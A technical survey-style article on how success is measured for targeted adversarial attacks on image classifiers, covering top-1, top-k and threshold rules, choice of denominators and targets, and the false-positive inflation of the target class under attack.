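# Metrics for targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: false-positive inflation, top-k success and threshold crossing

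## Targeted attacks and the three ways a classifier's output is read

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores an image against a fixed list of classes such as "cat", "school bus" or "stop sign". An adversarial attack alters the image so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing. In the best-known example, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) reproduce in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon. Any wrong class would have satisfied those attackers. A targeted attack is more demanding because the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand (the target class, written t) and starts from a source image whose true class is different.

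Whether a targeted attack succeeds depends on how a system uses the classifier's output. That output is a list of numbers, and systems turn it into decisions in different ways. The same altered image can therefore succeed against one system and fail against another, even when both run the same network.

### From an image to scores

A network with m classes computes one real number for each class, z₁ to zₘ. Practitioners call these numbers logits. A logit has no fixed scale and can be negative; a larger one simply means more support for its class. A last step converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1. Where every image has exactly one label, the usual conversion is the softmax:

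pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

These scores add up to one, so no class can gain without others losing. Where an image may carry several labels at once (a beach photograph can show a dog, a ball and the sea), each logit instead goes through a sigmoid of its own:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Sigmoid scores need not add up to anything in particular.

Suppose a network has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax scores are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the sigmoid scores are about 0.95, 0.88 and 0.50. The order is the same because both functions rise with the logit. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the softmax scores unchanged but raises every sigmoid score. An attacker can therefore increase the softmax score for fox by raising the fox logit or lowering the other two, but can increase its sigmoid score only by raising the fox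 logit.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Without some limit the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of a fox, and nobody would call the classifier's answer a mistake. Most experiments therefore set a perturbation budget ε, which bounds the difference between the attacked image x′ and the source image x:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p identifies the norm used to measure the size of the change. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole difference, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use an L∞ budget of 16/255, which they describe as common practice. This means that no colour value may change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other researchers set no budget and look for the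 smallest change that works. Some don't use a norm at all. For example, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, study "unrestricted" attacks, which may change pose, viewpoint and background as long as people still recognise the subject. A success rate from that setting is a poor guide to one measured at 16/255.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier reports any class but the true one. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with face recognition, where an untargeted attacker wants to pass as anybody else to escape detection, while a targeted attacker wants to pass as one particular authorised user. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong class.

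How much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and gradients and can compute which pixel changes raise the logit of t. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in this setting in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used three image collections (vegetable seeds, dishes of food and AI-generated pictures) at four resolutions each, attacked the most robust of sixteen models in every case, and recorded the mean squared pixel error at which 90% of attacks succeeded. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the error of untargeted ones, and the hardest target class needed 3.0 to 6.5 times. The average factor is only about 1.5 to 2 when measured by the L2 length of the perturbation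 instead of squared error.

A black-box attacker has less information. Some black-box attacks query the system and use the scores it returns, while others use only the label. A transfer attack needs no queries, because the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate network and then tries it on the victim. A specific wrong answer is much harder to get this way. Wang and colleagues computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tested them on other networks. The SU attack scored 100% on ResNet-50 itself, 6.2% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 0.9% on ViT, a network of the newer transformer type. The Everywhere Attack scored about the same on ResNet-50 (99.8%) but reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT, a difference that the white-box figures alone would not reveal.

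### Three ways of reading the output

One way to read a classifier's output is to take only the class with the highest score, as a photo library does when it files every picture under a single label. The attack then succeeds only if the target class t scores higher than every other class. If t falls just short, the library doesn't record it.

*Some systems show the top k classes.* A plant-identification app, for example, might list the five most likely species and let the user choose. For the attack to succeed, t only has to appear on the list. The user then sees a false suggestion, which they may or may not accept.

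*The system acts when the score of t reaches a threshold τ.* A camera system might sound an alarm whenever the score for "knife" reaches τ, even if other classes score higher. The operator chooses τ by weighing missed alarms against false alarms. Deepfake detectors, which separate manipulated images from authentic ones, use such a threshold in practice. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), each detector assigns an image a margin and labels it "manipulated" if the margin is zero or more. The attacks in that paper push a fake's margin below zero, causing a missed alarm, whereas a targeted attack on the knife camera raises the "knife" score to cause a false alarm.

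An attack on the earlier photograph can succeed under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose an attacker targeting fox raises its logit from 0 to 2.5, leaving cat at 3 and dog at 2. The softmax scores become roughly 0.51 for cat, 0.19 for dog and 0.31 for fox. The photo library still files the picture under cat, so the attack fails by that rule. But fox is now among the two likeliest animals, which it was not for the clean photograph. An alarm on fox's softmax score goes off if τ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. If the network uses sigmoids, fox scores 0.92 and triggers an alarm with τ at 0.9, although cat still scores higher.

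### One class against the rest

To see how an attack affects t, one can group all other classes as "not t" and sort images into four cells. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 clean images, of which 100 belong to t.

| | Classifier reports t | Classifier does not report t |
|---|---|---|
| Image belongs to t | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Image does not belong to t | 99 false positives | 9,801 true negatives |

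A true positive is an image of t that the classifier reports as t, and a false positive is an image of something else that it reports as t. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of images outside t, here 99 / (99 + 9,801), or 1%. Even at this rate, more than half of all reports of t in this table are wrong (99 out of 189), because there are 9,900 images outside t and only 100 images of t.

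Depending on the decision rule, a classifier "reports t" when t ranks first, when t is among the top k classes, or when the score of t reaches τ. The same network therefore has a different table under each rule. Under any of them, a successful targeted attack moves an image along the bottom row of the table, from the true negatives to the false positives. The false-positive inflation of t is the resulting increase in its false-positive rate over the rate on clean images.

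The literature does not always use "false positive" in this sense. Yuan and colleagues reserve "false positive attack" for images that a person cannot recognise but the network classifies with high confidence. They count most adversarial images as false negatives, because the network misses an object that people can see. This division suits a detector with one class of interest, such as malware. With many classes, every wrong top label is both a false positive and a false negative. For example, a panda labelled as a gibbon is a false negative for panda and a false positive for gibbon, and which error matters depends on who acts on the label.

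### Four choices behind a success rate

Any published figure for a targeted attack depends on the decision rule, which images are counted, how t is chosen, and whether the result is compared with the clean rate. Papers do not always state these choices. Wang and colleagues give only one formula for the success rate, and it counts every image whose reported class differs from the true one, which is the untargeted event. Their targeted figures cannot come from this formula, because SU scores 0.0% on an adversarially trained network that errs on about 40% of images under even weak untargeted attacks. The 0.0% makes sense only if the table counts images classified as t.

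The choice of which images to include in the denominator can change a success rate severalfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that neither belong to the target class nor are classified as it before the attack. The deepfake study counts only fakes that the victim detector caught before the attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) is stricter. When measuring the transfer of untargeted attacks, it counts an image only if the surrogate and victim networks both classify the clean version correctly and the attack fools the surrogate. Suppose both networks are right on 800 of 1,000 images, the attack fools the surrogate on 400 of those, and 100 of the 400 also fool the victim. The transfer rate is 25% by this definition, but 10% if the denominator is all 1,000 images. The narrow count suits comparisons of methods because it isolates transfer from the networks' accuracy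 and the attack's strength on the surrogate. Dividing by all images is more useful to someone who runs the victim network and wants to know how many altered images will get through.

The choice of t also matters because some target classes are harder to reach than others, as the gap between the average and the hardest target showed. Wang and colleagues use test images that each come with a target label, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues try every class in turn. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that always targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At the other extreme, they describe an attack that changes one pixel of a small photograph and has a reported success rate of 70.97%. That rate counts every image that reached at least one target class, so an attacker who needs a specific class cannot expect to match it.

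The clean rate is the easiest of the four to leave out. If a classifier reports t for 3% of clean images outside t, and for 5% of the same images after an attack, the attack accounts for two of those five percentage points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues keep these existing errors out of the success rate by excluding images that already go to t, but the reader then can't tell how often the classifier mistakenly reported t before the attack.

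### Success criteria in early tools

Software for testing classifiers treated several of these choices as settings from early on. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, presented a Python toolbox of that name which kept the success criterion separate from the attack, the model and the measure of distance. It offered five criteria:

| Criterion | An image counts as adversarial when |
|---|---|
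| Misclassification (the default) | the top class is not the original class |
| Top-k misclassification | the original class is not among the top k |
| Original class probability | the score of the original class is below a threshold |
| Targeted misclassification | the top class is t |
| Target class probability | the score of t is above a threshold |

The five criteria cover all three decision rules, but not for both kinds of attack. The top-k criterion checks only whether the original class has dropped out of the top k. None of the five checks whether t has entered it, though users could write their own criteria. The documentation of a later version of Foolbox adds a sixth criterion, which requires some class other than the original to pass a threshold. That version also lets users combine criteria, for example to require that an attack put t first and drive the original class out of the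 top five. Perceptron, another toolbox for testing robustness, lists the same six.

The Foolbox documentation also warns that a threshold below 0.5 for the score of t does not guarantee that the reported class has changed. Softmax scores add up to one, so a class is certain to rank first only if it scores above 0.5. With sigmoid scores, which need not add up to one, no threshold below 1 guarantees the change, as in the earlier example where fox scored 0.92 but cat scored 0.95.

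A Foolbox criterion takes the logits of the altered image and the label of the original, but not the classifier's output on the clean image. A source image that the classifier already mistakes for t therefore meets the targeted criterion without any alteration. The choice of t could also go unnoticed. If the user of one of the optimisation attacks named no target, Foolbox used whichever wrong class a simpler, untargeted attack had reached, which is likely to be an easy target. Rauber and colleagues told users to report the criterion, input images, attacks and distance measure along with their results, but did not include the rate at which the classifier outputs t on clean images.

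## Top-1 targeted success rate

Most papers on targeted attacks report the share of attacked images for which t is the classifier's first choice. If a test uses N images, and x′ᵢ is the attacked version of image i with target class tᵢ, this targeted success rate is

S = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ]

where f(x′) is the class with the highest score, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A target that wins with a score of 0.35 adds as much to the rate as one that wins with 0.99.

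Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, express the same quantity as the probability that the classifier reports t, given that someone has attacked the scene. They bought six US road signs, put black and white stickers on them to make the classifier mistake each one for each of 15 other signs, and photographed the 90 results. The classifier reported the intended sign in 86 photographs, a targeted success rate of 0.9556. It reported a wrong sign in all 90. The 95% confidence interval for the targeted success rate is roughly 89% to 98%, but this treats the photographs as independent even though they show only six signs.

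### Which images enter the average

The formula leaves open which images make up N. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, and a test set holds 1,000 of them, 100 per class. An attacker adds the same pattern to every picture to make the network report "truck". The invented results are:

| Images | Number | Reported as truck when clean | Reported as truck after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
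| Trucks | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Other classes, classified correctly when clean | 720 | 0 | 144 |
| Other classes, misclassified when clean | 180 | 30 | 81 |

Over all 1,000 images, the success rate is 320/1,000, or 32%. It is 225/900, or 25%, excluding the trucks, and 144/720, or 20%, excluding the misclassified images as well. A pattern with no effect would score 12%, 3.3% and 0% on the same three measures, because the network classifies 120 of the clean images as trucks.

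The 32% is hard to defend because it counts trucks that the network correctly recognised as successes for the attacker. The 20% counts only images that the attack moved from the right class to t, while the 25% is the share of non-trucks that a user of the system would see labelled as trucks, up from 3.3% before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude only images that belong to t or were already classified as t, which would give a rate between 20% and 25%. If the 30 non-trucks labelled as trucks before the attack all keep that label, 195 of the remaining 870 images have moved to "truck", or 22.4%.

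Published definitions differ in which images they count. *UPSET and ANGRI* (Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues, 2017) counts a success when the top class is t and the true class is not, which limits the rate to images outside t but ignores how the network classified the clean image. This hardly matters for the paper's handwritten digits, where the networks classified 97% to 99% of clean test images correctly, but it could matter for its small colour photographs, where they classified only about 87% correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) skips every image that the network misclassifies before the attack, on the grounds that attacking it would be trivial.

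Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, divide by the total number of images in the test set. Their formula has a "≠" where the definition needs "=", so it literally gives the share of images that miss the target. The accompanying text describes the number of targets reached, and only that reading fits the results. PGD (projected gradient descent, a strong attack that takes many small steps) scores 0.99 or 1.00 throughout, while a single-step attack scores between 0.00 and 0.27. The "≠" was probably copied by mistake from the formula just above, which defines the "fooling rate" (the share of images whose label changes) and does need it.

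In several of their tests, the fooling rate is slightly lower than the targeted rate, for example 0.27 against 0.28 on EfficientNetV2-B0. By the definitions given, this can happen only if the network already assigned some clean images to t, because every image that moves to t has changed its label and so counts toward both rates. These clean mistakes are counted as targeted successes although their label never changed.

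### Who picks the target

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe three ways of choosing t. In the average case, they pick a wrong class at random. In the other two, they attack the image once for every wrong class, then keep the easiest class (the best case for the attacker) or the hardest (the worst case). For a fixed budget, the best-case rate is the share of images that the attack can move into at least one wrong class, and the worst-case rate is the share that it can move into every wrong class.

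Targeting every wrong class takes a lot of computing when there are 1,000 classes, so on ImageNet (the standard large collection of labelled photographs) Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets per image. Such a sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including the hardest class for an image, so the sampled worst case is usually easier to attack than the true one. They also point out that in the best case, which uses the easiest wrong class for each image, a classifier with 80% accuracy needs no attack on 20% of images because it already misclassifies them.

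A targeted attack's success rate can be much higher when it counts images that reach any wrong class than when it averages over all target classes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) took 500 small photographs from ten classes and tried to move each one to each of the nine other classes by changing a single pixel. On a network called AllConv, 19.82% of these attempts succeeded, while 68.71% of the images reached at least one wrong class in the same runs. The two rates were 23.15% and 72.85% on a second network, and 17.09% and 63.53% on a third.

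If every attempt on AllConv had an independent 19.82% chance of success, about 86% of images would have been misclassified as at least one target. The actual figure was only 68.71%, which means that the successes were concentrated in images that could be moved to several targets, while other images could not be moved to any. Which targets succeed also depends on the image's class. Su and colleagues could often get a cat classified as a dog but hardly ever as a car.

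A repeat of the test used the original, less noisy version of the photographs and included only images that the network classified correctly. The targeted rate on AllConv fell to 3.56%, and the share of images that the attack moved to at least one wrong class fell to 22.67%. The cleaner photographs and a shorter search for the right pixel also made the attack harder, so the stricter choice of images doesn't account for the whole drop.

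Many papers use the least likely class (the one with the lowest score for the clean image) as the target instead of a true worst case. This takes very little computation and makes the task harder. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a standard attack to generate adversarial images on ResNet-50, then tested them on four other networks. The average success rate was 38.6% with random targets and 25.8% with the least likely ones.

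Filus and Cruz-Duarte object that the least likely class depends on incidental features of the image, such as the background, and on the network under test. The same image may therefore have different targets on two networks, and nobody can say why a particular target was hard. They propose a fixed table that pairs each class with the most and the least similar other class. They took similarity from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning, or from language models. Whether the target was the most or the least similar class mattered a great deal for weak attacks. With WordNet targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack on EfficientNetV2-B0 succeeded for 30% of images when t was the most similar class and for 4% when it was the least similar. PGD succeeded for nearly every image in both cases.

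A fixed table makes networks comparable, but averaging over targets still hides classes that the attack cannot reach. Sarkar and colleagues trained a generator to produce, for each target digit, one pattern that can be added to any image. It had trouble with 0 and 1. When they penalised visible changes more heavily, it stopped producing patterns for these two digits and used the permitted change on the easier ones.

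### Accuracy under targeted attack

A defender may care less about whether the network reports t than about whether it still reports the truth. For source images outside t, every attacked image ends up in one of three places, so

S + A + O = 1

where S is the targeted success rate, A is the accuracy under targeted attack (the share of images still given their true class) and O is the share that goes to any other class. Only when O is zero does one minus the accuracy equal the success rate.

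In the tests by Filus and Cruz-Duarte, the single-step attack changed the label of 94% of images on the network MobileNetV2 when it aimed at the least similar class according to the language model BERT. The targeted success rate was 0.00, so almost all of the changed labels were classes other than the target. Someone who saw only the targeted success rate would think the network had withstood the attack.

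The best-known dispute over these two measures concerns the defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It trains a network on clean images and attacked copies of them, and penalises differences between the logits of each pair. The threat model was white-box, with an L∞ budget of up to 16/255 on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack, aimed at random or least likely classes with at most 10 steps, and reported the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. Their Inception v3 network kept 27.9% accuracy. The same network with ordinary adversarial training kept 3.9%, and the best earlier defence kept 1.5%.

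No targeted success rate was reported. With an accuracy of 27.9%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 72.1%, depending on how many of the misclassified images were classified as the target class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* and reported both accuracy and targeted success rate. They attacked the ImageNet residual network released with the defence's code, keeping the white-box setting and the budget of 16/255. Their attack used random target classes and ran for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6% and the targeted success rate was 98.6%, so the remaining 0.8% of images were classified into other wrong classes. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

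| | Kannan and colleagues | Engstrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | released residual network |
| Budget (L∞) | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Targets | random and least likely | random |
| Steps | at most 10 | up to 1,000 |
| Accuracy under targeted attack | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Targeted success rate | not reported | 98.6% |

The defence's developers accepted Engstrom and colleagues' result but told them that the 27.9% came from other models, which had not been released. The 98.6% therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but we don't know how the original models would have held up against a longer attack. The step count was certainly part of the problem, because raising it from the default 20 to 100 in the developers' own evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy significantly.

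Researchers also disagreed about whether to test defences with targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues did so on the advice of other researchers, who held that accuracy under untargeted attack means little on ImageNet because confusing two similar dog breeds is enough to lower it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the advice was about evaluating attacks. An attacker who can force a chosen class has achieved more than one who can force any error, but a network that resists only targeted attacks may still fail when the attacker will accept any mistake. Engstrom and colleagues are right about this, so the 27.9% accuracy would have been a limited claim even if it had been correct.

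### Budget and number of steps

A success rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget ε, so some papers plot the rate against ε. Engstrom and colleagues plotted it from 0 to 16/255 for the defended network and an undefended one. The curve also helps to check the attack. Any change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the success rate of an ideal white-box attack cannot fall as ε grows. If a measured curve dips, or levels off well below 100% at budgets large enough to replace the whole image, the attack is probably flawed.

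The number of steps should be chosen with the same care. PGD repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score of t, and brings the image back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. If PGD stops too early, it may fail on images for which a successful change exists. Engstrom and colleagues found that this generally happened with logit pairing. The defence made the loss (which the attack tries to reduce) bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps on the defended network than on the undefended one. With enough steps, both networks had an accuracy of roughly 0% at 16/255.

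*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found the same weakness in a related defence, clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of randomly paired clean images similar. On handwritten digits, the defence's accuracy under attack dropped from 62.4% to 4.1% when the attack used a better number of steps, step size and number of random restarts. A digit model with adversarial logit pairing, however, kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest attack in the paper.

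An earlier defence, defensive distillation, also failed. It trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

In all these cases, the measured success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Random trials are an even weaker guide. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one directly.

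The top-1 targeted success rate cannot distinguish between networks when every attack succeeds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports 100% attack success on all the networks it tests. It instead compares them by the average size of the change an attack needs, which is still larger for more robust networks.

### Recent results for transfer attacks

Targeted success rates in transfer attacks are far below 100%, and nearly every part of the setup affects them. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 images in ImageNet format, an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, a step size of 2 and 200 iterations. The high number of iterations follows a 2021 finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson that targeted attacks need many more iterations to converge than untargeted ones.

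Their own method uses the observation that networks detect the target from different parts of the image. It divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random at each iteration, and pushes each of these and the whole image towards t. It can be added to existing attacks. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for images computed on ResNet-50 with random targets, first without the method and then with it.

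| Victim | CE | Logit | SU | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.9 / 14.1 | 9.1 / 22.3 | 11.1 / 21.9 | 41.4 / 55.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 44.9 / 62.3 | 70.0 / 78.5 | 72.5 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 87.7 |
| VGG-16 | 30.5 / 52.2 | 61.9 / 69.3 | 63.9 / 67.4 | 77.2 / 81.9 |
| Swin | 5.2 / 19.0 | 13.4 / 28.8 | 21.3 / 34.2 | 41.5 / 54.2 |
| Average | 21.1 / 36.8 | 38.6 / 49.7 | 42.2 / 50.7 | 60.9 / 69.8 |

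CE raises the softmax score of t, while Logit raises its logit directly. SU favours patterns that also work on parts of the image, and CFM mixes in features from other images during the computation. The addition raises the success rate in every cell, but the gains are smaller than the differences between victim models. Logit alone, for example, reaches 70.0% on DenseNet-121 and 9.1% on Inception v3.

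The network on which the attacker computes the images matters just as much. CFM without the addition averages 60.9% success when the images are computed on ResNet-50, but only 17.7% with VGG-16 and 12.7% with Inception v3. Each average leaves out the attacker's own network, so the three cover slightly different victims. A ResNet-50 with light adversarial training works even better against some victims. It raised Logit's success on Swin, a transformer, from 13.4% to 23.2%, and to 41.6% with the addition.

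The same attack at the same budget can have very different success rates in different papers. For SU from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Zeng and colleagues report 63.9%, but Wang and colleagues (2026) report 6.2%. For the Everywhere Attack on the same pair of networks, the 64.2% in the 2026 paper is within the range of the 2025 results. The tenfold gap for SU must come from some other part of the setup, perhaps the number of iterations, the image transformations or the trained weights of the networks. Neither number can be treated as a general measure of SU's strength until someone runs both setups side by side.

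### Near misses

If an attacker wants a photograph of a bus to be classified as an ambulance and the network reports a fire engine, the attack counts as a failure under the targeted success rate, just as if the network had still reported a bus. Su and colleagues call this outcome "semi-successful", but they count an attack as a success only if the reported class is the target t. The rate does not measure how close t came to first place, which would require t's rank in the network's list of classes.

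The untargeted count has the opposite flaw, because it counts any wrong label as a full success, however slight the mistake. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how often such slight mistakes occur in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They selected 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, attacked them with PGD (50 iterations, with a large perturbation budget of 38/255) and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and tested the resulting images on the other networks. This gave 289,244 adversarial images that transferred from one network to another.

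Of these, 71.1% ended up in a class that was already among the top five for the clean image, and 59.6% in one of the top three. The true class ranked first, so the attack had mostly raised a class that the network already ranked second to fifth. Many of the new labels were also close in meaning to the true one. When the source image showed a dog or another canine, the network predicted a different canine in 84.6% of cases.

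Larger groups of classes receive more mistakes by chance, but this explains little of the pattern. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so if mistakes fell evenly on all wrong classes, only about 13% of those from canine images would land on another canine. For cats and their relatives, with 13 classes, the even share would be about 1%, but the measured share was 51.3%. Canines also count for more in the totals because their images transferred more often. They make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the adversarial ones.

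Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many apparent successes are plausible confusions, and ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count the same as misreading a road sign. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) had already proposed scores to address this in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. One counts a label change as a success only if the WordNet similarity between the old and new classes is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 in their tests. Another does the same with visual similarity, which they measure by comparing the network's last-layer weights for the two classes. A third requires the original class to drop out of the top K, regardless of similarity.

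One study tested seven attacks on four networks with 10,000 correctly classified images. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, did poorly under the top-K requirement. It never pushed the original class below third place, and almost always just swapped the first and second classes. Counting only changed labels doesn't distinguish this from an attack that pushes the original class far down the list.

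Filus and Cruz-Duarte's Dissimilarity Metric uses no threshold. It ranks all classes by their closeness to the true class in the network's weights, then averages the rank of the reported class on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.31 when their attacks aimed at the least similar class according to the image-language model CLIP, and 0.13 when they aimed at the most similar. These averages include attacks that missed the target class t, so an attack can raise them by pushing an image far from its true class without reaching t.

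All of these scores measure distance from the original class. The same similarity formulas could give partial credit for a near miss if they compared the reported class with the target t instead. The harder problem is that confusing two classes can be harmful even when they are similar in meaning or appearance. Zhao and Stamm's experiment includes speed limit signs for 25 and 45, which are close by any such measure, yet a car that confuses them could drive at nearly twice the permitted speed.

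## The false-positive rate of the chosen class, before and under attack

A targeted success rate covers only the images an attacker has altered. In use, a classifier receives both altered and ordinary images, and either kind can be misclassified as the chosen class, t. The false-positive rate of t includes both kinds of error.

### Definitions

The baseline false-positive rate, FPR₀, is the rate for t on clean images. The rate under attack, FPRₐ, is the same rate for a stream in which attackers have altered a share a of the images outside t, always with t as the target. (When t is rare, this share is almost the same as the share of all images.) Inflation, the increase from FPR₀ to FPRₐ, can take two forms:

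difference: D = FPRₐ − FPR₀

ratio: R = FPRₐ / FPR₀

In the earlier truck example, where the attacker altered every picture, the false-positive rate rises from a baseline of 3.3% to 25% under attack, a difference of 21.7 percentage points and a ratio of 7.5.

"False-positive inflation" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice, has standard names for closely related rates. Its false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostors whom a system accepts as the person they claim to be, which is the false-positive rate when that person is the chosen class t. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, takes its definition of FAR from the standard ISO/IEC 19795-1:2021.

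The ordinary FAR assumes "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) calls this assumption far from reality, because an attacker will present the genuine user's data or an imitation of it. The paper also describes "wolves", inputs that match the stored records of many users. An attacker who finds one is accepted at a higher rate than the FAR. FPR₀ likewise measures how often the classifier reports t by accident, so it doesn't limit how often a deliberate attack can succeed.

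### Mixing clean and altered images

Suppose N images outside t reach the classifier and attackers have altered a share a of them. The (1 − a)N clean images produce (1 − a)N·FPR₀ false positives. Let s be the targeted success rate when every source image lies outside t and the target is always t. The aN altered images then produce aN·s false positives. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

FPRₐ = (1 − a)·FPR₀ + a·s

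If attackers alter every image outside t, a is 1 and the false-positive rate equals s. This is why the 25% in the truck example is a success rate in the previous section and a false-positive rate here.

The equality holds only if the success rate counts every image outside t. Some papers exclude images that the network already classified as t, which gives a lower rate, m. If the excluded images are still classified as t under attack, s = FPR₀ + (1 − FPR₀)·m. For the trucks, m was 22.4%, and the conversion gives 25% again.

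Inserting the mixture formula into the two measures of inflation gives

D = a·(s − FPR₀)

R = 1 + a·(s/FPR₀ − 1)

The difference between the false-positive rates before and under attack grows in proportion to the share of pictures attacked. It barely depends on the baseline rate when that rate is small, but the ratio of the two rates depends strongly on it. If the attacker alters a tenth of the truckless pictures, the network classifies 5.5% of all truckless pictures as trucks, an increase of 2.2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.65.

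Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, published the same mixture for biometrics, with room for several kinds of attack:

GFAR = π₀·FAR + π₁·SFAR₁ + π₂·SFAR₂ + …

Here GFAR is the global false acceptance rate, π₀ is the share of impostors who use no fake, π₁ is the share who use the first kind of fake, and SFAR₁ (spoof FAR) is the rate at which the system accepts that kind of fake. The SFARs correspond to s. The formula for an image classifier that faces several attack methods at once needs the same extra terms, because each method has its own success rate.

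Earlier researchers estimated SFARs without making any fakes, by assuming that a fake scores exactly like the genuine trait. Under that assumption, the system accepts fakes as often as it accepts genuine users. Biggio and colleagues wrote the paper partly to correct this assumption. They examined the scores of actual fakes (fingers cast in gelatin or latex, printed photographs, masks), which mostly fell between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users, so the assumption tended to overstate the danger.

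For a digital attack on an image classifier, assuming that the success rate s equals the true-positive rate can underestimate s, because the attacker can raise the score of the target class t directly rather than imitate a real member of t. Engstrom and colleagues measured a 98.6% success rate on a defended ImageNet network, which is higher than the share of genuine images that ImageNet classifiers usually get right.

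The formula also assumes that the success rate measured in the laboratory applies to the images that attackers choose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define a targeted risk that is close to s. They fix one target class and average over all source classes to measure how easily an attacker can force the classifier towards that class. They weight the source classes equally so that class frequency does not obscure the geometric difficulty of the change. An estimate for a deployed system needs the real frequencies. Suppose 95% of a camera's images show cars and 5% show bicycles, and an attack causes 10% of the car images and 90% of the bicycle images to be classified as t. The success rate is 50% with equal weights, but 14% if the attacker alters every image from the camera.

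### The average baseline

Readers can calculate a classifier's average baseline false-positive rate from its accuracy alone. Suppose a test set has C classes with n images each, and the classifier reports its top k classes for every image, making kCn reports in all. A report is correct if it names the image's true class, which can happen at most once per image. The top-k accuracy, acc_k, is the share of images for which this happens. So acc_k·Cn reports are correct, and the other (k − acc_k)·Cn are false positives for the classes they name.

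Divided among C classes, this makes (k − acc_k)·n false positives per class on average. Each class has (C − 1)·n images outside it, and therefore

average FPR₀ = (k − acc_k) / (C − 1)

When only the top-ranked class counts, k is 1 and the numerator is the error rate. The accuracies in the following table are illustrative.

| Classes | Reported classes (k) | Top-k accuracy | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
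| 10 | 1 | 98% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 80% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 95% | 0.41% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 0.40% |

The network with 1,000 classes makes ten times as many errors as the one with ten, but its average baseline is about a tenth as high because the errors are spread over many more classes. The last row shows that the average baseline for a top-5 list can't fall below 4/999, because even a perfect classifier has to list four wrong classes for every image. A classifier that lists k classes at random has a top-k accuracy of k/C, and the formula correctly gives k/C for its baseline too.

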